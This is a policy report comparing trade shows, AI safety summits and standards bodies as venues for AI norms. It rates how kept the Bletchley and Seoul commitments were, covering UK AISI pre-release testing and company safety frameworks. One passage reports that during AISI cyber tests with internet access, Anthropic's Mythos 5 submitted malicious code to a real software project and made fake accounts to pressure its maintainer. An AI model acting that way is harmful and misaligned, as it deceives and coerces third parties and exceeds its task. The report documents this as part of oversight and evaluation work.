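# Where AI norms get set: trade shows, safety summits and standards bodies compared

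## Three kinds of venue and how to judge whether a promise was kept

A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act. An expectation about artificial intelligence (AI) counts as a norm when most developers and users of AI systems either follow it or feel obliged to justify not following it. Suppose an AI company misses the date it set for publishing its safety tests. If it then publishes an explanation because officials or journalists want one, the expectation has some influence on it. If nobody asks and the company stays silent, the company had only stated an intention, and no norm applied to it.

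Much of the effort to set AI norms takes place in three kinds of venue: commercial expos, summits between governments, and the committees of standards bodies.

Trade associations and events companies run commercial expos, earning money from exhibitors and visitors. The best known, CES in Las Vegas, belongs to the Consumer Technology Association, the American electronics industry's trade body. Manufacturers, buyers, investors and reporters attend, and the main results are product launches and deals. A promise made on stage, unlike a signed deal, binds nobody under contract law, and the organiser sets rules only for the exhibition floor. An expo can still affect conduct, because buyers who see many exhibitors doing something the same way will expect others to do it too.

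A host government convenes a summit and decides whom to invite. Britain brought together 28 countries and the European Union for the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies met to discuss safety testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Governments at a summit can issue declarations and companies can make commitments, but neither creates a legal duty. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice about member states' vote on whether to endorse the Paris summit text, labels the text an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, in its subject line.

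Standards bodies are permanent organisations with formal committee procedures. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards institutes, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical technology, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. Experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the outcome, write a draft, circulate it for comment, revise it and put it to a vote of the national members. This usually takes years. The result is a document of numbered requirements that anyone may adopt but that is usually not mandatory.

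Some events straddle these types. The New Delhi summit had a trade fair attached, and Shanghai's World AI Conference is a trade fair that issues declarations. The summits themselves form a short series:

| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
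| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France and India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

### Commitments, declarations, standards and law

A commitment is a public statement by a named company or government that it will do a stated thing. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Signatories that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. No court enforces such a commitment directly,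 but it may acquire some legal weight because consumer-protection agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose public claims mislead its customers.

A declaration is a text in which governments state shared aims, usually without a duty or a deadline. The quickest way to recognise one is by its verbs. In the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU signed, the leaders "recognize", "affirm", "call for" and "strive to promote", but do not commit to finishing anything by a set date. The ministers who met the next day came a little closer to a dated commitment, stating an "ambition" to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for consideration before the Paris summit. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

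Standards bodies produce formal standards, which are far more exact, so an auditor can check a company against each requirement. Using a standard is voluntary, and the pressure to use it comes from customers who won't buy without a certificate or from laws that refer to it. The EU uses the legal route systematically, through harmonised standards. These are European standards whose use gives a legal presumption that a product meets an EU law. A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard but must then show compliance another way, which is often more trouble.

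A de facto standard is a technical rule that people follow because most others use it, whether or not a formal body has adopted it. For example, Adobe released the PDF format in 1993, and offices everywhere used it long before ISO made it a formal standard in 2008. Nobody had to promise to use it, but people who didn't ended up with documents that others could not open.

Law binds those who never agreed to it, and regulators and courts can impose penalties. A company also cannot rewrite a statute, whereas it can rewrite its own commitment at any time.

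### How a short event can shape an industry

It is not obvious why a gathering of a few days should alter how companies behave. Management scholars have studied the question under the name "field-configuring events", where a field is a set of organisations that form a recognised area of activity, such as an industry with its regulators, suppliers and professional associations. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define these events as temporary social organisations, such as trade shows, professional gatherings and technology contests, that both reflect and shape the development of professions, technologies, markets and industries. They give six defining features:

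1. The event brings people of diverse professions, organisations and places together in one location.
2. It lasts a limited time, from a few hours to a few days.
3. It gives them unstructured opportunities to talk face to face.
4. It includes ceremony and drama.
5. Participants exchange information and work out together what is going on.
6. It generates social and reputational resources that participants can use elsewhere.

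The sixth feature explains the most. Lampel and Meyer give the example of early bicycle races, where inventors showed off their designs. A race measured only speed, but the maker of the winning bicycle gained a reputation that helped sell bicycles to people who would never race. Similarly, a company that signs a pledge beside heads of government gains standing it can use with customers, recruits and legislators.

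Some events have what Lampel and Meyer call a strong field mandate, either because the key players grant them formal authority or because they have no serious rival. The annual meetings of the American Bar Association are an example. Others have a weak mandate and work mainly as places to meet, so any influence comes through the small groups that form there. Events in a young field tend to settle definitions, practices and vocabulary, while those in a mature field mostly confirm what members already believe. The AI summits showed some sign of settling vocabulary, since "frontier AI" was the central term at Bletchley Park and remained prominent at Seoul. But the term does not appear in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration, so the vocabulary had not settled very firmly.

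The problem with the definition is that all six features describe the form of an event, and none requires the event to change anything. A routine sales conference has all six, as does an AI summit. Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz (2015), in *Field-Configuring Events*, acknowledge the common criticism that the concept lacks focus and therefore explanatory value, and add that researchers have tended to pick prominent events such as the Olympic Games. The concept is useful for the mechanisms it points to, but judging whether a particular event set a norm requires separate evidence of what people did afterwards.

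Raghu Garud's 2008 study of conferences on cochlear implants illustrates the mechanism. A cochlear implant gives profoundly deaf people a sense of sound by stimulating the hearing nerve electrically. In the 1980s, single-channel devices, which sent one signal into the inner ear, competed with multichannel devices, which split sound by pitch and sent the parts to different places along the inner ear. Supporters of single-channel devices stressed simplicity and safety, while supporters of multichannel devices stressed how much speech a patient could understand. So the two sides disagreed about which test a device should pass as well as which device was better.

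Garud followed a series of professional conferences as an ethnographer, watching the field's members argue. Lampel and Meyer, drawing on Garud's earlier work with Michael Rappa, describe how public agencies, here the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issue general guidelines that are open to conflicting readings. Each firm reads them in favour of its own technology. A conference presents the rival readings to the same audience, and a contested argument can emerge as the legitimate view. In 1988 the NIH held a consensus conference, a format in which a panel hears the evidence and writes a joint statement. The panel concluded that multichannel implants might have some superior features for adults. The multichannel design became the standard.

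Manufacturers and surgeons would probably have moved to multichannel devices without the conference, because those devices did turn out to convey speech better. The conference can fairly be credited with giving hospitals and regulators an official reason to move sooner. It left open questions that, as the NIH noted in the mid-1990s, researchers had to resolve later. Participants could eventually count how many words a patient understood, an advantage that meetings on AI norms often lack.

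### What repeated summits did for climate policy

Most early research on field-configuring events looked at single events, or short series, that had succeeded. *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic?* (Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben, 2013) examines a long series with a disappointing record, the United Nations climate conferences. Countries have met under a 1992 convention every year since 1995, except in 2020. The third meeting, in Kyoto in 1997, produced binding emission targets for industrialised countries, but the fifteenth, in Copenhagen in 2009, failed to produce the intended successor. The researchers interviewed 28 people around the 2008 and 2009 talks and 11 more experts later, observed 13 major climate events, and coded all 204 issues of a daily negotiation bulletin that covered the conferences from 1995 to 2011.

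The study looked at whether a meeting has a real time limit, so that participants feel they must decide now, and whether it is open, so that people who do not normally meet, such as campaigners and negotiators, can talk. Ordinary conferences had less pressure and more openness. One observer at the 2008 meeting in Poznań welcomed its low importance because everyone was relaxed and more willing to hear new issues. High-stakes conferences had the pressure but lost some of the openness.

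Copenhagen ended up with neither. Technical negotiators had not reconciled their governments' positions, so the organisers tried to force a result by raising the stakes. They called the meeting a summit, the UN sought the advertising industry's help to publicise it, and separate preparatory meetings for national leaders ran alongside the technical ones. The two groups lost touch with each other, rumours spread of a parallel informal process, and far more people came than the venue could handle.

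Schüßler and her co-authors call the long-run result "field maintenance", meaning a great deal of activity that keeps a field going without changing its rules. In the journal version, *On melting summits* (2014), they add that such a series can survive its lack of results because diverse participants find attendance useful for their own purposes, while what they do there has little connection to the institutions at the centre. Attendance can therefore stay high while decisions are delayed. In *Durban as a case in point* (2011), Schüßler writes that the later conferences were good at postponing decisions, developing roadmaps and scheduling further events.

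Their data predate December 2015, when the same series of summits produced the Paris Agreement, so a stalled series can start moving again. The complaint persists, though. *Built to Fail*, an Inside Climate News article on the 2025 conference in Brazil, quotes a scholar who describes the rhythm of the meetings as "ritualized to their detriment".

The comparison with AI is imperfect in both directions. Cutting emissions requires millions of organisations to change what they do, whereas at most a few dozen companies build frontier AI, and a host can get their chief executives into one room. But the AI summits lack the climate talks' treaty, permanent secretariat and agreed quantity to reduce, and each host has been free to choose a new theme, as the successive titles (Safety, Action, Impact) suggest.

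### Five questions and five ratings

A company's pledge, a declaration by 80 governments and a clause in an ISO document are hard to compare directly, but the same five questions apply to all three.

1. What exactly did someone promise, and by when?
2. Where did people draft the text?
3. Who can check whether the promise was kept?
4. What did the promiser do afterwards?
5. What did breaking the promise cost?

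The answer to the fourth question, the follow-through, gets one of five ratings. *Kept* means the promiser did the stated thing by the stated date. *Kept in form only* means it met the wording of the promise but not its evident purpose. *Late* means it did the thing after the date. *Dropped* means it stopped or never started, whether or not it said so. *Impossible to tell* means nobody outside has the information, or the promise was so vague that nothing would count as breaking it.

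Suppose an invented company, Northgate, announces at a summit in June: "From 1 January we will give the national AI institute access to each new flagship model at least 30 days before release, and publish a summary of its findings on release day." The start date, the 30-day minimum and the duty to publish can be checked, but Northgate decides which models are flagships. Northgate's lawyers and the host's ministry settled the wording by email in April and May, before the chief executive read it out at the summit. The institute knows when its access began. The public can see the release date and whether a summary exists, but not whether the institute tested the same version that customers got.

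In February Northgate releases a model after 35 days of testing, with a summary, so the promise is kept. In August it releases another after only 6 days of testing, and the summary appears in November, so both parts are late. In December it sells a still more capable model to everyone under the name "preview", says that previews are not flagships, and sends the institute nothing, so the promise is kept in form only. If Northgate had deleted the pledge from its website and ended the testing, the rating would be "dropped". If neither side had disclosed any dates, it would be impossible to tell whether the promise was kept. The promise is specific and fairly easy to check, but breaking it has few consequences for Northgate. Two newspapers run critical articles, one member of parliament asks a question, and no customer leaves.

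One common mistake in ratings like these is to credit an event with a text that officials wrote somewhere else, which is why the ratings ask about drafting. EU documents make the timing of the summit texts unusually easy to see. For Bletchley Park, the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that member states had finished voting on the communiqué by 17:00 on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. On 8 May, 13 days before the Seoul summit, the European Commission asked for approval to sign, according to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). The draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the Paris summit, still had "XX" for the number of countries but already described the summit's discussions in the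 past tense.

New Delhi followed the same course. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated nine days before the leaders were due to meet, listed the endorsing countries as "A, B and C", as placeholders. The final text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), differs only in small corrections of language. The list of signatories was still open. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected, with both the United States and China endorsing it. The summit served as a deadline and a place to collect signatures, and without it there would probably have been no text, but the discussions in the hall did not produce the wording.

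The other mistake is to read too much into a promise that was easy to keep. The Seoul commitment on safety frameworks applied to developers "unless they have already done so", and that part required nothing new of a company that had already published one. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most of their agreements partly because they tend to sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Judging a promise therefore requires knowing what the promiser was doing before, and what similar companies that promised nothing did over the same period. If signers and non-signers published frameworks at about the same rate, the venue probably had little effect. A company that tested one model in ten, promised to test them all and then tested six in ten has broken its promise, but it has changed its behaviour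 much more than a company that promised to go on as before.

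## Bletchley Park 2023: government testing before release

All the countries present at the Bletchley Park summit endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The next day a smaller group met to discuss testing, and Britain, as chair, published a statement of the session's conclusions. That statement, rather than the better-known declaration, is the source of the idea that concerned AI companies most, that governments should test powerful models before the public gets them. Britain also published an account of the whole event, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which is the host's own description and commits nobody else.

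In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories warn that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They "resolve" to cooperate on understanding the risks, while accepting that national policies may differ, but only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. The only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories hope to meet again. The achievement was diplomatic, since both China and the United States signed. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped run the summit as the prime minister's representative, was unusually frank about what it had left unsettled when he testified to MPs a week later. He said that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious at the outset (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

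### What the companies agreed to

The statement on testing lists ten companies among the participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In the UK government's published version, companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that developers should devise and run safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test the models, both before and after deployment.

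The text does not oblige companies to hand over their models to anyone. It also doesn't specify which models are covered, how many days testers would get, or what would happen if they found something dangerous. The closest it comes to a dated promise is Britain's plan for its new AI Safety Institute to build a testing process in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

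Governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", a clause that became important three years later. Most of the companies present were American, so on a plain reading the US government would take the lead in testing their models. Other governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory, and the text encourages governments to work together, but it gives Britain no right to see an American model early.

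British politicians gave a firmer account. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen "the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Clifford told MPs on 8 November that nine companies, presumably counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, had agreed to work with governments on testing for the most extreme risks before releasing their next models. The next day, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let the institute do pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release.

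When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access, Clifford replied that the second-day statement showed the developers had agreed to give access for testing extreme risks. The statement contains no such agreement. He also told her that the arrangement was not law, that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and that officials were still negotiating access contracts with the three leading labs.

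The promise of access predates the summit. In June 2023, Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reported Sunak's claim that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were "committed to give early or priority access to models". Only Anthropic replied when asked how this would work, and it offered general support. The UK government's November press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quoted two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the institute, but neither promised it access to a model. Probably the three labs had an informal understanding with the government that went back to the summer, and ministers stretched it to cover every company present. Other companies may have given private assurances, but the government never published any.

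Clifford said the officials wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. For a chatbot, that meant testing through the chat window, and for an open-source model, it meant testing the whole thing. They were not asking for a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. The developer would keep no log of the testers' questions for use in later models, because a list of questions about weapons is itself sensitive. Clifford wanted the state involved because companies don't know enough about secret threats to test for them, and because competition would make them hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted that it could take that long again.

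China signed the declaration but did not take part in the testing session. Clifford attributed this to jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies did not then serve customers abroad. That reasoning is weaker now, because developers all over the world build on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

### The dispute of 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that the testing arrangement had largely failed. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, only London-based Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of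 global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

The House of Commons committee that had questioned Clifford took up the matter in May. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's members were "concerned" and wanted the government to say which models the institute had tested. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that they also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the summit agreement.

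The published statement contained no promise for the labs to break, but if ministers described the Bletchley agreement correctly, Anthropic failed to honour it with Claude 3. The labs' defenders can fairly say that a company should not be held to a commitment that exists only in a politician's speech. However, ministers had told Parliament that these companies had made commitments, and any company that disagreed had about five months to correct them. In his reply to Politico, Clark discussed the difficulty of testing and did not deny that Anthropic had agreed to it. Leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected suited both sides, since the government could claim a success and the companies got credit for cooperating.

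Some of the difficulty was real, because the institute was six months old and the access contracts had to deal with trade secrets and security. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and of OpenAI's o1. On the ministers' version of the promise, Google DeepMind kept it in the first year, and Anthropic and OpenAI were late. For most of the other companies it is impossible to tell.

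### What the institute has tested since

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Fortune (2025) noted that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change in the same week that the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. The institute gained no power over developers from the change. That September, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that there was still no rulebook requiring developers to share their models. By then campaigners were also accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises in the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

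The public record of access is patchy. These are the main cases for which something is known:

| Model | Developer | Released | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | October 2024 | Yes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Yes |
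| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, to selected partners | Unclear; AISI published results the same month |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Late summer 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026, to selected partners | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Yes |

The evidence that Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 is the wording of a parliamentary question. In January 2026 an MP noted this access and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan (2026), replying for the government as AI minister in *Artificial Intelligence*, refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute receives, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The Commons committee had asked for similar information in 2024. Narayan added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

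Some secrecy is reasonable before launch, because a list of models under test would reveal when companies planned to release them. But the minister's answer also covered models already released, for which that reason mostly no longer applies. As a result, the public usually learns of a test when the institute or the developer chooses to mention it, and of a refusal only through a leak. The table therefore probably makes the record look better than it was.

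When the institute does publish, the results can be very specific. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten and completed a second simulated attack that no model had managed before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Reports like these show that the institute had access to the model and what the model could do. They are less informative about how long the testers had before launch, or whether their findings changed the developer's plans.

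The testing itself carried risks. AISI (2026) reported that, in cyber tests where the agents had internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The institute stopped its most dangerous cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls on internet access and set up live monitoring. It could resume most of its work only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

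### Autumn 2026: Washington goes first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. If Politico's 2024 account of Claude 3 was accurate, that claim is wrong. The Mythos release was, at most, the first known case since access had become routine.

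Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government avoided criticising the company, and a spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The launch fell during AISI's own pause, though nothing public links the two. Because of the pause, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if it had received the model.

A political explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official's justification: "Because they're American companies". The official wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and said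 this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Early British access to GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American testers had already finished with it, which is possible. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

The request set back the British institute, but it was compatible with the Bletchley statement, in which each government is responsible for the testing of models developed in its own country. It did contradict the British claim to privileged access, which had always rested on speeches and private contracts.

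The reversal came quickly. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the deal would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

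In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's best model, at least 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Access has resumed since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's pre-deployment testing, which included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The Next Web had proposed judging whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before launch. Mythos 5.2 did, but one later model is not much evidence about what will happen the next time Washington objects.

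Observers drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any national AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw a loss for safety generally, since AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and he wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

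Newton-Rex is right about the weakness, but a British law would have solved less of it than he suggests. During the Bletchley summit, the Labour Party said it would require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release (UKTN, 2023). It came to power in July 2024, but in November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel anyone. Such a law could have blocked releases in Britain, which would put strong pressure on a company that wants British customers. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, so there was no British release to block. The institute has not asked for such powers either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), published the day after the reported reversal, it said it did not want to mandate requirements for developers and proposed working with them on best practice that might later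 become formal standards.

Labs have therefore faced few consequences for withholding a model. In 2024 they received critical articles and a paragraph in a committee report. In 2026 Anthropic received only critical articles, and the British government did not rebuke it. For a few weeks that autumn, an American lab risked more by sharing a model with London than by withholding it.

### The promises Britain kept

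The institute is the clearest success, since Britain promised a public body able to test frontier models and built one. *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and the first published results on models the institute had tested that April. Britain also narrowly met the one target that resembled a deadline, when joint tests in late 2024 examined new models within the year the statement had named. Bloomberg now describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

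The summit deserves only part of the credit. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told MPs that the work had begun about six months earlier as a government taskforce, which was already hiring from universities and industry. Its budget was £100 million over two financial years, and the government had said funding would continue at that level to the end of the decade. The summit gave ministers a deadline for the taskforce to show results and a reason to make it permanent. Without Bletchley, Britain would probably still have had a testing team, but a smaller one that was easier to close.

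Other governments followed. The United States announced its own institute just before the summit, and Britain had partnerships with the American institute and the government of Singapore from the start, according to the UK government. The declaration mentions only a network of scientific research, but the idea of a network of institutes took shape at Seoul, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. The institutes have survived, but not all with the same purpose. The American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network could do little for AISI in September 2026, because institutes in third countries had no better claim on American models than Britain did.

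In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. It has drawn less notice than the summit texts but may have spread further than any of them. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's established tool. It would then be a de facto standard, without requiring companies or governments to promise anything.

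Britain also announced that South Korea and France would host further summits, and both did. Clifford told MPs that the two hosts had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, though he conceded that the scope was up to them. France dropped "safety" from its summit's title.

The scientific report has the best record of the summit's promises. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence. Each country would nominate experts, preferably academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in the British technology ministry would draft the report. It would summarise existing research and set priorities for more, without recommending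 policies.

At the hearing, the MP Aaron Bell asked whether a text that needed the agreement of 28 people would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that the next summit was only six months away, and that the organisers had chosen Bengio partly because he accepted that deadline. The first version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, appeared in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, with 30 countries involved. The full report, titled International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and a second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

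This promise rates as kept on the five questions. It had a named author and a deadline, and anyone could check whether the report existed. It also required little of governments, which only had to nominate experts, and nothing of companies. Bell's worry still applies, because a yearly report on AI describes models that their developers have usually replaced by the time it comes out. But the summits needed a common description of the risks that no single government or company had written, and Bengio's panel has supplied one before each summit since Bletchley.

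## Seoul 2024: published safety frameworks and the promise to stop

At Bletchley Park, companies left ministers to describe what the companies had agreed, but in Seoul six months later they put their names to a written text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations accepted the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai) from China.

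AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full wording. In eight numbered commitments, the signatories promise to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether a model has reached them;
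3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by protecting unreleased model weights from theft;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign people, responsibilities and money to the work;
7. tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
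8. explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing the risks.

Only one promise had a date, the publication of a safety framework before the Paris summit.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be contained is the strongest commitment any company has signed at a summit, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and so decides what would oblige it to stop. The introduction also allows companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may revise that too.

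The American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government added them to its page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

### Where the idea came from

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul summit. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. A month later, ahead of Bletchley, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued guidance that began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul.

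All three documents rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

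The Seoul text made this structure a general expectation. Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, the other signatories' record is a better measure of what the summit achieved.

### Who published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a list of who has published. In December 2025 it stood at 12 of the 20:

| What they had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
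|---|---|
| A framework, first issued before Seoul | Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), OpenAI |
| A framework, first issued after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a plan for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both companies are best rated as having kept the promise in form only. The six companies in the last row had dropped it, at least up to that point.

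The deadline very likely explains why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks within a week of each other, on 3, 8 and 10 February 2025. The Paris summit opened on 10 February. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year.

xAI also met the date, but only with a draft, which covered future models that the company was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months and missed that date as well. The final Risk Management Framework came out on 20 August 2025, so xAI rates as late.

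The latest check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades only nine developers, seven of them signatories, on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework, 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's count is the last full one.

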